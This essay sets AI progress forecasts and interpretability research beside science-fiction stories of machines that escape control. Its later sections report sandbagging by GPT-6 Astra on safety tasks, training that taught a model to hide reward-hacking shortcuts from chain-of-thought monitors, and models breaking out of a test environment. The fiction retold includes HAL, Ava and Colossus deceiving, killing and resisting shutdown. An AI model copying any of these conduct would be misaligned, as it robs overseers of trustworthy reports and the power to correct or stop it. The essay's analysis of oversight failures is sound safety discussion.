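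The multiplier got the worst grade. After the scenario came out, the research group METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues concluded that they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025 and lowered their starting figure. By their new estimate, AI helped about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally thought it did at the start. A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh, because AI's usefulness had grown a good deal during the year.

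By August, the AI Futures Project judged that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, up from its earlier estimate. At 75%, by mid-2027 a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also added two ways of forecasting when AI would take over coding, one based on how much it speeds up programmers and the other on how much AI companies earn. The team admitted a clear miss as well. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but this had not happened.

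In the newest grade, from 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) used a new METR investigation of Anthropic to calculate that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. According to Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had thought such an acceleration only about 4% likely.

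"Five months ahead" doesn't contradict "70–90%", because the August grade covers a range of things, including revenue, while the November grade covers only the quantity that matters most for an intelligence explosion. The comparison is also easy to get wrong because METR measured overall progress, whereas OpenBrain's multiplier covers only algorithmic progress. Under the scenario's rule, overall progress at twice the usual speed corresponds to a multiplier of about 4, which OpenBrain reaches in March 2027.

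The forecasters moved their forecast by years because of one investigation, which is a large step. The commentator Zvi (thezvi) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a complete AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought the forecasters were mostly catching up with what the companies had been saying publicly for months.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into one index. METR estimated that this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.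 They attributed most of it to AI, and Lifland and colleagues cite the researchers' guess of about 80%.

Employees who used the best internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the figure of a few months earlier. Staff can badly overestimate such gains. In METR's earlier trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, the company as a whole could be moving only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would take about half the time.

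If AI can speed up the rest of the work too, the pace could keep rising, but if the rest consists of experiments that can't be shortened, the company's pace will soon level off. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck ahead. This is perhaps its most important finding, but readers cannot check it because, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version.

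Anthropic had the right to withhold evidence, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company withheld most of what the researchers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its general conclusions, and it said that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thought too much was missing, and some doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on.

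Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this situation. The company meets it when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress, compared with the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it might meet the threshold "imminently". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's findings that the company had already met it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the withheld material. She calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

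In the toy model, this kind of compounding means roughly that *a* stays above 1. A single doubling of the pace doesn't establish that, especially when the true figure could be 1.5 or 2.8. Cotra said that the debate most urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

### Research judgement and messy work

In *AI 2027*, the last skill in which people outperform machines is research taste, the ability to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. In January 2027, Agent-2 has the taste of a below-average OpenBrain scientist, and the best human researchers still contribute that June.

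Real models may already have caught up with human experts on some tasks. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste is improving. Kokotajlo did not change his because it was already higher.

If the result carries over to work inside a laboratory, AI could do the part of research that people were expected to keep, and laboratories would waste less computing power on poor experiments. But most research gives slower and less clear results than a task with a checkable answer, and an AI that can choose the next experiment may not be able to choose a direction for the next two years.

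Ramez Naam, a novelist and technology writer, makes a similar objection to the forecast in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The scenario's prediction of when AI would take over coding relied on a METR chart of the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Naam argues that such tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He compared the chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and found that AI managed much shorter tasks in real work. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied.

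Naam's objection also applies to METR's 1.9, which comes from test scores. It doesn't refute METR's finding that Anthropic's research is going faster, because Anthropic has published little data of the kind Naam uses, and most of his data comes from other companies. Both could be right if AI is speeding up research a great deal through thousands of short, tidy jobs while people handle the messy parts. Agent-4 has no people to do that for it, so the scenario eventually needs AI to do well by Naam's measure too.

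### Steep trends and surprised forecasters

People often take their own surprise as a sign that AI capabilities jumped. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that progress had surprised nearly everyone. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

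The biggest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026.

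Most forecasters did get one thing right. They expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, and there has been little.

Todd blames his missed predictions on two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he assumed that progress would fall partway back to the older, slower trend, but it stayed on the faster one. He also misread test scores. When ability grows exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but it barely shows on a chart. A model can therefore seem stuck for a long time and then seem to leap, even though its rate of improvement hasn't changed. Most of the surprise in Todd's data came from a steep trend that people had expected to flatten. An unexpectedly steep trend can be as hard to prepare for as a sudden leap, but past data gives more warning of it.

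Researchers had already argued about apparent leaps in capability in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed tasks on which models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produced most of the leaps. For example, if a ten-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will get about one answer in 1,000 right. At 80% per digit it gets about 11% of answers right, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. The score therefore stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the underlying skill improves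 smoothly.

All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right way to measure a capability. A burglar who can pick only nine of the ten locks on the way to a vault gets no money. Hacking is often similar, since an attack may fail unless every step succeeds. A modest improvement at each step can therefore turn a model that nearly always fails into one that often succeeds.

Claude Mythos Preview looked more like a sudden jump in capability than any other publicly known model in 2026. Anthropic restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. The AI Futures Project treated it as above the long-term trend on Anthropic's overall capability index. That index combines many tests, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain was in hacking.

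### What outsiders notice

Gradual gains in capability can look sudden to the public when a company withholds some of its models. In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini in late 2026. It then keeps Agent-2 private, and few outsiders know what it can do. Agent-3 follows in March 2027, also in private. When OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July, the technology industry is stunned. The public never had access to the generation in between, while OpenBrain's staff saw each advance as it happened. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that OpenBrain cites the danger of AI that speeds up AI research as its reason for telling the public less.

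For a while, real companies did not behave like this. In early 2026 a reader pointed out to the AI Futures Project that customers seemed to get the best coding agents only about a month after the companies' own staff, and one of the scenario's writers agreed. By autumn the gap at Anthropic had widened. According to The Indian Express, METR found three unreleased models behind the acceleration, one that had finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October.

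Zvi points out that with only the public models on the chart, someone could reasonably see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. Adding the internal models makes the climb itself steeper. The two readings suggest different futures, because a single step might never recur, while a steepening climb may continue to steepen. Until METR published its findings on 5 November, hardly anyone outside Anthropic had the data to tell which reading was right.

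Gwern's story describes the opposite failure. The leap happens on the company's own computers and appears in its logs, but the staff miss it because they are asleep and the chart shows an average. Vinge's expedition lives beside its machine for a year and barely notices when the machine overtakes them. A laboratory that tracks only one overall index, such as METR's headline figure for Anthropic, could also miss a sudden gain in a single dangerous skill, which is a good reason to test hacking separately.

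## What the builders believe and what they understand

Vinge's expedition and the staff in Gwern's story misjudge what their machines can do. Builders can also be wrong about a machine's goals or about whether their safeguards will work.

The most dangerous mistake a team can make is to trust safeguards that don't work. A team that underestimates a machine with the right aims is pleasantly surprised, and one that misreads the aims can still switch the machine off if the safeguards work. Misplaced trust in the safeguards often comes from underestimating the machine's abilities, because safeguards that would contain a weak machine may not contain a clever one.

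### HAL's perfect record

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a television interviewer asks HAL 9000 whether its enormous responsibilities ever make it lack confidence. HAL answers that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake or distorted information, and calls the series "foolproof and incapable of error". It is already concealing the real purpose of the mission from the two astronauts on duty, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole.

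HAL later reports that a part in the ship's antenna will fail within 72 hours. Bowman fetches the part, and the two men find nothing wrong with it. Mission Control's identical computer on Earth indicates that HAL is mistaken. The controller who reports this admits it sounds incredible. HAL blames human error and suggests putting the part back to see whether it fails.

Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, where they believe HAL can't hear them, and agree to disconnect its higher functions if it turns out to be wrong. HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole and three crew members in hibernation and locks Bowman out of the ship. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL.

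The finished film barely explains any of this, but *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026) points out that in an early screenplay Mission Control blames a conflict between HAL's "truth programming and the instructions to lie". In Arthur C. Clarke's sequel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, discovers that officials had ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission, although he had built it to report information without distortion or concealment. The crew's deaths would end this conflict because HAL would have nobody left to deceive.

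By this account, the people responsible for HAL misjudged its aims. They gave it a second order without checking whether it could obey both. They could have found the problem before launch by giving the computer on Earth the same secret and having testers play the crew for a few months. There is another chance during the flight, just before HAL reports the faulty part, when it asks Bowman whether he has doubts about the mission and mentions the tight security and the rumours of something dug up on the Moon. Bowman assumes HAL is working on a routine report about the crew's state of mind. Someone who knew about the order might have recognised the questions as a symptom, but Bowman did not know because the order was to keep the secret from the crew.

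The astronauts misjudge HAL's abilities when they hide in the pod, and this ruins their plan to disconnect HAL before it can react. The computer on Earth was a good safeguard and caught HAL's mistake. The crew would probably have survived if they had acted on that result out of HAL's sight.

Rojas thinks HAL is a more useful warning than Skynet because HAL becomes deadly without hating anyone. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a catastrophe needs only a very capable machine and people who can't fully specify what they want. They are right that the machine needs no malice, but HAL's trouble comes from two explicit orders, and a careful engineer could have found the conflict by reading them. The instructions given to a real model only partly determine its behaviour.

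### Nathan's test

Nathan Bateman in *Ex Machina* expects his robot, Ava, to deceive people. He brings Caleb Smith, a programmer at his search company, to his remote house for a week, supposedly to judge whether Ava is conscious. He has chosen Caleb carefully. Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)* describes how Nathan uses Caleb's search data to engineer a bond between Caleb and Ava.

Power cuts keep interrupting Caleb's meetings with Ava and turning off the cameras. Ava is causing them, and uses one to warn Caleb not to trust Nathan. When Caleb learns that Nathan intends to replace Ava with a newer model, he agrees to help Ava escape. The plan is for Caleb to get Nathan drunk, steal his key card and reprogram the doors to open instead of locking when the power fails. Ava will then cut the power.

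Nathan reveals that this was the real test. *A Good Game of Chess*, in Bright Lights Film Journal, quotes the speech in which he calls Ava "a rat in a maze" with one way out, which required imagination, manipulation, sexuality and empathy. He had watched them make the plan through a battery-powered camera he put in the room, so he has stayed sober. But Caleb had guessed that Nathan might be watching, and had reprogrammed the doors on an earlier evening while Nathan lay drunk. The power fails and Ava walks out, kills Nathan with the help of Kyoko, an older robot that he treats as a servant, and leaves Caleb locked in the house.

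Nathan is right about most of Ava's abilities, but he underestimates Kyoko, which he considers harmless. He knows that Ava is trying to get out, because he set up the test that way. A writer in Bright Lights Film Journal asks whether Ava truly wants freedom or is only playing the game Nathan programmed it to play. The answer makes little difference to Nathan's safety. He thinks the test ends when he announces the result, but the announcement does not affect Ava's behaviour.

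Nathan's fatal mistake is to assume that his safeguards still work. When he learns that Caleb plans to reprogram the doors, he assumes Caleb has not done it yet, though he could have checked the door program in a few minutes. He could also have noticed the risk when he designed the test. To see whether Ava could win somebody over, he put a person with a reason to free it inside the house, within reach of the key card. A colleague might have objected, but Nathan works alone.

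Real laboratories face a similar difficulty when they test for dangerous abilities. The test has to give the system a reason to use its full ability, and the containment has to withstand an ability nobody has measured yet. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests of their hacking skill. According to Rojas, OpenAI named persistence as one of the causes. When agents were given tasks they apparently couldn't solve, some gave up, but others reasoned more about the problem and tried increasingly risky ways to finish.

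### A missing designer in *WarGames*

At the start of *WarGames*, more than a fifth of American missile officers fail to launch in a drill they believe is real. The military replaces them with a computer that constantly simulates nuclear wars. Stephen Falken wrote its learning program, but gave up the work after his son died and now lives on an island under another name. His former assistant, John McKittrick, runs the system.

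A teenager called David Lightman gets in using a password Falken left behind, the name of Falken's son, and starts what he thinks is a computer game. The computer keeps playing to win after the connection is cut, and begins looking for the codes to launch real missiles. David tries to explain this after his arrest, but McKittrick doesn't believe him because he suspects David of helping foreign agents.

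McKittrick knows what the computer can do but not what goal it is pursuing. He could have found out by asking, when the military connected it to the missiles, whether it treated a simulation differently from a war. The film resolves this by bringing back Falken, who remembers that he was trying to teach the program that some games cannot be won. The computer finally learns this by playing noughts and crosses against itself.

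Staff leave real laboratories too, and take knowledge with them. But bringing back the person who designed a current model may not do much to explain why it behaves as it does.

### Designed machines and trained ones

The misunderstandings in these films have human causes. Officials hid the secrecy order from the people who worked with HAL. McKittrick never learned what Falken knew. In each case, someone knows the explanation or a file contains it, and the plot can end when somebody finds it. In other stories, the machine becomes self-aware without explanation, as Skynet does.

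Real developers may be unable to explain why a model gave a particular answer, even when nobody is hiding anything. An algorithm sets the model's weights, so the developers could not find the reason even in a complete record of their own decisions.

Science fiction has been slow to take up machine learning. In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, Walton looked mainly at a decade of short stories and found that writers mostly kept to twentieth-century questions, such as whether a machine can feel or fall in love. Hugh Howey's "Machine Learning" (2018), about robots that build a lift into space and then revolt, contains little machine learning despite its title. In Holli Mintzer's "Tomorrow is Waiting" (2011), a student accidentally creates a conscious Kermit the Frog for a school assignment.

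Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021) comes closer. A scientist wants to open up the "black box" of the robot Klara's mind. But Walton objects that Klara is hard to understand the way people are, not the way trained models are, because Klara narrates the novel and often explains its reasons.

Walton uses the theorist Jenna Burrell's distinction between three reasons an algorithm can be opaque: companies or governments keep it secret, people lack the technical knowledge to follow it, or the scale and nature of machine learning make it hard for anyone to follow. The astronauts in *2001* don't understand their computer because information is kept from them, while McKittrick lacks the technical knowledge to understand his. Films seldom show the third kind of opacity, which would leave even Chandra and Falken unable to follow their machines.

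Exceptions include Gwern's story and *AI 2027*, both by people who follow AI research closely. An earlier one is Richard Powers's novel *Galatea 2.2* (1995), in which a novelist and a scientist train a neural network to write about English literature. In *Greg Hooper reviews two artificial intelligence novels*, Hooper thought that Powers's network was a bit too good but made all the mistakes a real one would. He also praised Powers for knowing that engineers would have to build the structure of language into such a network, because it could not learn human language. Current models learn language from text, so Powers's network now looks modest.

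Walton warns against the opposite mistake of imagining that models teach themselves. People decide what data to use, what counts as success and how to present the result. Developers may have rewarded a harmful behaviour they never programmed, and they remain responsible for releasing the model.

### Looking inside a model

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that AI companies don't understand how their own creations work. He repeated his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the conditions under which a system is trained, but they don't decide every detail of what results.

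Amodei called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* offers steam engines as a counterexample, since engineers built working ones before anyone understood the physics. The comparison is fair but not entirely reassuring, because many boilers exploded during that period.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model from its internal workings. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers could see the model's internal pattern for Dallas activate the one for Texas, which then combined with the one for "capital" to activate Austin. The model had worked out the answer in two steps instead of recalling it.

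Researchers had found more than 30 million such patterns in one medium-sized Anthropic model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so they had probably found about 3% at most. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems by 2027. But he also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, which might be years before anyone could reliably check it. He wrote that he was very concerned about deploying such systems in that state, but he did not promise to delay deployment until they could be checked.

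In October 2026 the outlook appeared to improve. Researchers had long believed that a network with too few neurons, its basic units, packs unrelated concepts into the same one. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who helped establish this view and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others misread the evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the cat and car neuron responds to a V-shaped outline that both have. It also responds to foxes' faces and to flames of that shape.

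| Study | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata's project at OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | 1.7% of neurons interpretable |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | About 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | About 90% have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately |

In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures, which many readers compared, are not like for like. The fairer comparison is between the two results for GPT-2 XL, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata had the help of modern AI tools the second time, but the improvement is still very large. Goodfire followed up in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which describes neurons as predictable units that researchers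 can summarise briefly.

Work at Anthropic suggests the same thing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output and tested their explanations by switching neurons off. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. For example, one neuron adds the name John both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, but these two uses rarely occur together.

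Understanding single neurons is not enough to understand a model. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. He also doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron with an innocent meaning could combine with others to form part of a dangerous plan. A safety check needs that guarantee more than most science does, because whatever remains unexplained could be dangerous.

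On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its effort from fully understanding models to safety problems it could help with within about 18 months. Nanda's team had already made a similar change, which he explains in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Neither team has declared full understanding impossible, although Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, said in 2024 that he never expected to see it, according to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad*. Lindsey's main reason for the shift is that problems have become pressing. In 2025 Amodei could still write that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI outside artificial experiments, whereas Lindsey lists attacks by Claude and other systems on real people and computers, and attempts to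 cover up forbidden actions.

The new methods can already expose misplaced confidence. Developers sometimes try to make a model safer by training it to forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested several ways of doing this and found that most appear to hide the knowledge without removing it. A company relying on one of these methods could pass its own tests while its model still held the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons helped auditors discover behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models, though this is easier for an auditor who has been told to look for something.

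### When a model's written reasoning misleads

Most developers rely more on reading a model's written chain of thought than on examining its neurons. Anyone can read the chain of thought, and according to thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google counts monitoring it among its most effective techniques. The method works only while models write down what they are doing.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward-hacking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took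 without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If both measures track the same shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, so the penalty very probably caused the change. This was a single small run, and Google did not release the resulting model. It still shows how a builder can damage a safeguard while trying to improve behaviour, and then be reassured by its results.

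Anthropic had a similar accident with a model that people did use. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the safety group Redwood Research, reports that the training process could respond to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in around 8% of training episodes. It was at least the second such incident at the company. In Anthropic's defence, the post adds that the company relied little on written reasoning when arguing that the model was safe. It also praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem.

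OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, when helping with safety research, invented obstacles and abandoned solutions that worked. They gave it matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as work to make AI more capable. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, recounts that Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and the company's monitors raised no alarm.

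The pattern resembles Agent-4's in *AI 2027*, but OpenAI's researchers have no evidence that Astra is following a strategy. Marcus Williams, who discussed the results publicly, thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats the tasks as suspicious but avoids openly refusing them. That would be much less frightening than sabotage, but it would still harm safety research. Chandra explains HAL's behavior by finding a secret order, but OpenAI's researchers have to run more experiments to settle the question.

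A better theory of training would help them know what to look for. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common as training goes on. According to the paper, earlier discussion had relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

### Admitting ignorance and carrying on

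HAL's makers believe it cannot fail, and in the 1970 film of *Colossus* the designer, Charles Forbin, is just as sure of his machine. Real builders seldom express such confidence about the technology as a whole. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though all three companies have since kept building more capable models. In September 2025 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

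Researchers in the wider field are also worried, though most are less so than Amodei. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance at 10% or more. Only one in five thought it more likely than not that people using AI in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for its choices.

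The answers are three years old, and most respondents were not building the leading models. People worried about AI may also have been more willing to take part. But the survey makes it hard to dismiss the companies' warnings as only advertising, since most of these researchers had no product to sell.

A builder can acknowledge the danger of AI and still be overconfident about containing it. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan tells Caleb that AIs will one day look back on people the way we look at fossil skeletons in Africa. He sees where the technology may lead, yet he trusts a door lock that he hasn't checked. A company's public statements about AI risk in general are weak evidence of how carefully it has examined its own containment.

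Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon combines the two attitudes. In the passages thezvi quotes, Google says it cannot rule out that the model, without protective measures, is approaching several thresholds, including one for the ability to undermine or evade human oversight. It then says it has added measures to ensure the model "remains safe to use". That may well be true, but how strong the measures need to be depends on what the model can do and what it is pursuing, so a company unsure about those should also be less sure about its safeguards.

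Events in 2026 support that caution. OpenAI's test environment failed to contain its models, and Anthropic's training process exposed reasoning that it was supposed to protect. Both companies had described the general danger well before their precautions failed. Unlike Nathan, they investigated and published their failures, and they deserve some credit for that.

Companies increasingly reach their safety decisions by running many tests and then making an overall judgement. So far thezvi has found the practical decisions of the three leading laboratories reasonable, but warns that the approach fails completely if the people in charge only want to look safe. It can also fail when they are sincere, as with HAL's controllers, who found it hard to believe that HAL was wrong even when results from a second computer indicated that it was.

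## How control is lost

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and Joseph Sargent's 1970 film adaptation, Charles Forbin designs a computer to run America's nuclear defences and ensures that nobody can interfere with it. He therefore has no chance to intervene, unlike Dave Bowman, who can still reach HAL's circuits after it has killed most of the crew, or Nathan Bateman, who could have checked the doors before Ava escaped.

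People can stop a machine only if they notice that something is wrong, decide to act, and have a way to stop it that works. Forbin's team notices almost at once but has no effective way to stop the machine. In other stories, and at OpenAI in 2026, the first problem was noticing that something was wrong.

### A defence computer without a switch

At the start of *Colossus*, the American president gives a computer sole control of the country's nuclear missiles. The argument is that a computer can't panic, take a bribe or start a war in anger. A review on a University of Sydney website, *Colossus (1970)* (2022), says the computer's code makes preventing war its imperative, and jokes that the contractor switches it on without beta testing.

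Colossus deters an enemy only if the enemy believes that nobody can sabotage it or call it off, so Forbin seals it inside the Rocky Mountains. In the film it has its own nuclear reactor, and a belt of radiation keeps everyone out. The defences against Soviet agents also prevent American engineers from getting in to correct a mistake. Forbin could not have left a way in for himself without weakening the deterrent. In the novel he tells the president that he has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the president dismisses them.

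Soon after it is switched on, Colossus announces that there is another system. The Soviet Union has built a similar computer, Guardian, which the CIA had missed. Forbin takes the discovery as a sign that Colossus is better than he thought. Colossus asks for a direct link to Guardian, and both governments agree. The two computers begin with simple multiplication and soon exchange mathematics that nobody on either side can follow.

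The leaders worry about their military secrets and cut the link. The computers demand it back, the leaders refuse, and each computer launches a missile at the other's country. The computers refuse to shoot the missiles down until the link is working again, and the leaders give in. In the novel, the computers destroy both missiles, but the explosions kill thousands of people. In the film, one missile gets through and wipes out a Siberian town, and the two governments tell the press that a test went wrong and a meteorite fell.

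The leaders discover in this scene that they have lost control, but they lost it earlier, when they switched Colossus on. The machine then had the missiles and nobody could reach it, though it was still doing exactly what everyone wanted and the president was congratulating the team. Cutting the later link between the two computers changes nothing, and refusing it in the first place would probably have brought the same threat a little sooner.

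From then on, the builders can only bargain with Colossus or deceive it. In the film, Forbin arranges a secret meeting with Guardian's designer, Kuprin. The computers find out, threaten Moscow to force Soviet agents to kill Kuprin, and put Forbin under constant watch. Forbin then pretends that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress so that Colossus will allow them some hours without cameras, and he keeps in touch with his team through her.

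The team tries two plans. Some programmers hide an overload in a routine test, but the attempt fails and Colossus has them shot. The other, much better plan is for technicians to replace the triggers in the missiles with fakes, which would remove Colossus's only real power without anyone having to enter the mountain. The work should take three years, but Colossus speeds it up by ordering both countries to aim their missiles at new targets, which gives the technicians a reason to open them. Colossus has been watching all along, and it sets off two of the missiles where they stand, killing thousands.

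The builders had given up every means of controlling Colossus themselves once they switched it on, so they could regain control only if it made a mistake. Their fake triggers might have worked against a less observant machine.

Critics disagree about why the makers of the film computer Colossus lose control of it. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes a computer that develops ambitions of its own and ignores all commands. The film podcast The Next Reel's *Colossus* argues that the machine is frightening because it doesn't malfunction. The podcast's reading fits the plot better. In its broadcast to the world, Colossus offers people a choice between peace under its rule and death, and either would end war. Its makers gave it the aim of ending war and the means to enforce it, but set no limits on what it could do to achieve that aim.

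### A test with a survival instinct

In James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), people try to find out in advance whether they could switch an AI off. Hogan, who had worked in the computer industry, discussed the subject with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

*The Two Faces of Tomorrow* opens with an accident on the Moon. A survey team asks the computer network to remove a ridge as soon as possible. The network controls a launcher that normally throws lunar rock into space for use as building material, and it uses the launcher to bombard the ridge while the team is close by. They barely survive. The network had picked the quickest method available, and nobody had told it that people must not be near the target.

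Much of the world depends on this network. Raymond Dyer, a computer scientist, is working on programs with more common sense, which wouldn't make that sort of mistake. But a program clever enough to understand people might also be able to resist them. Dyer and his colleagues can't settle the question by argument, so they install an AI called Spartacus on a new space station, cut off from the network on Earth. They give it a drive to survive, then attack its power supply to see whether it can stop them. Soldiers are on board, and as a last resort the military can destroy the station.

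Spartacus adapts faster than the planners expected. It repairs the damage, protects its power and turns its maintenance drones into weapons. People die, and the experimenters lose control of much of the station. The fighting stops only when Spartacus realizes the people are also thinking beings trying to survive.

The experiment answers Dyer's question by showing that people could not switch Spartacus off by ordinary means. They learned this on a space station instead of across the whole Earth. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a normal system would resist, because the experimenters gave Spartacus its motive. Hogan's ending is also optimistic. Spartacus becomes merciful because it understands that people have minds, but Ava understands Caleb very well and still leaves him locked in the house.

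### Sable and the night run

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The third story, which takes up the middle of the book, describes how that might happen, with builders who never get as far as looking for a way to switch the AI off.

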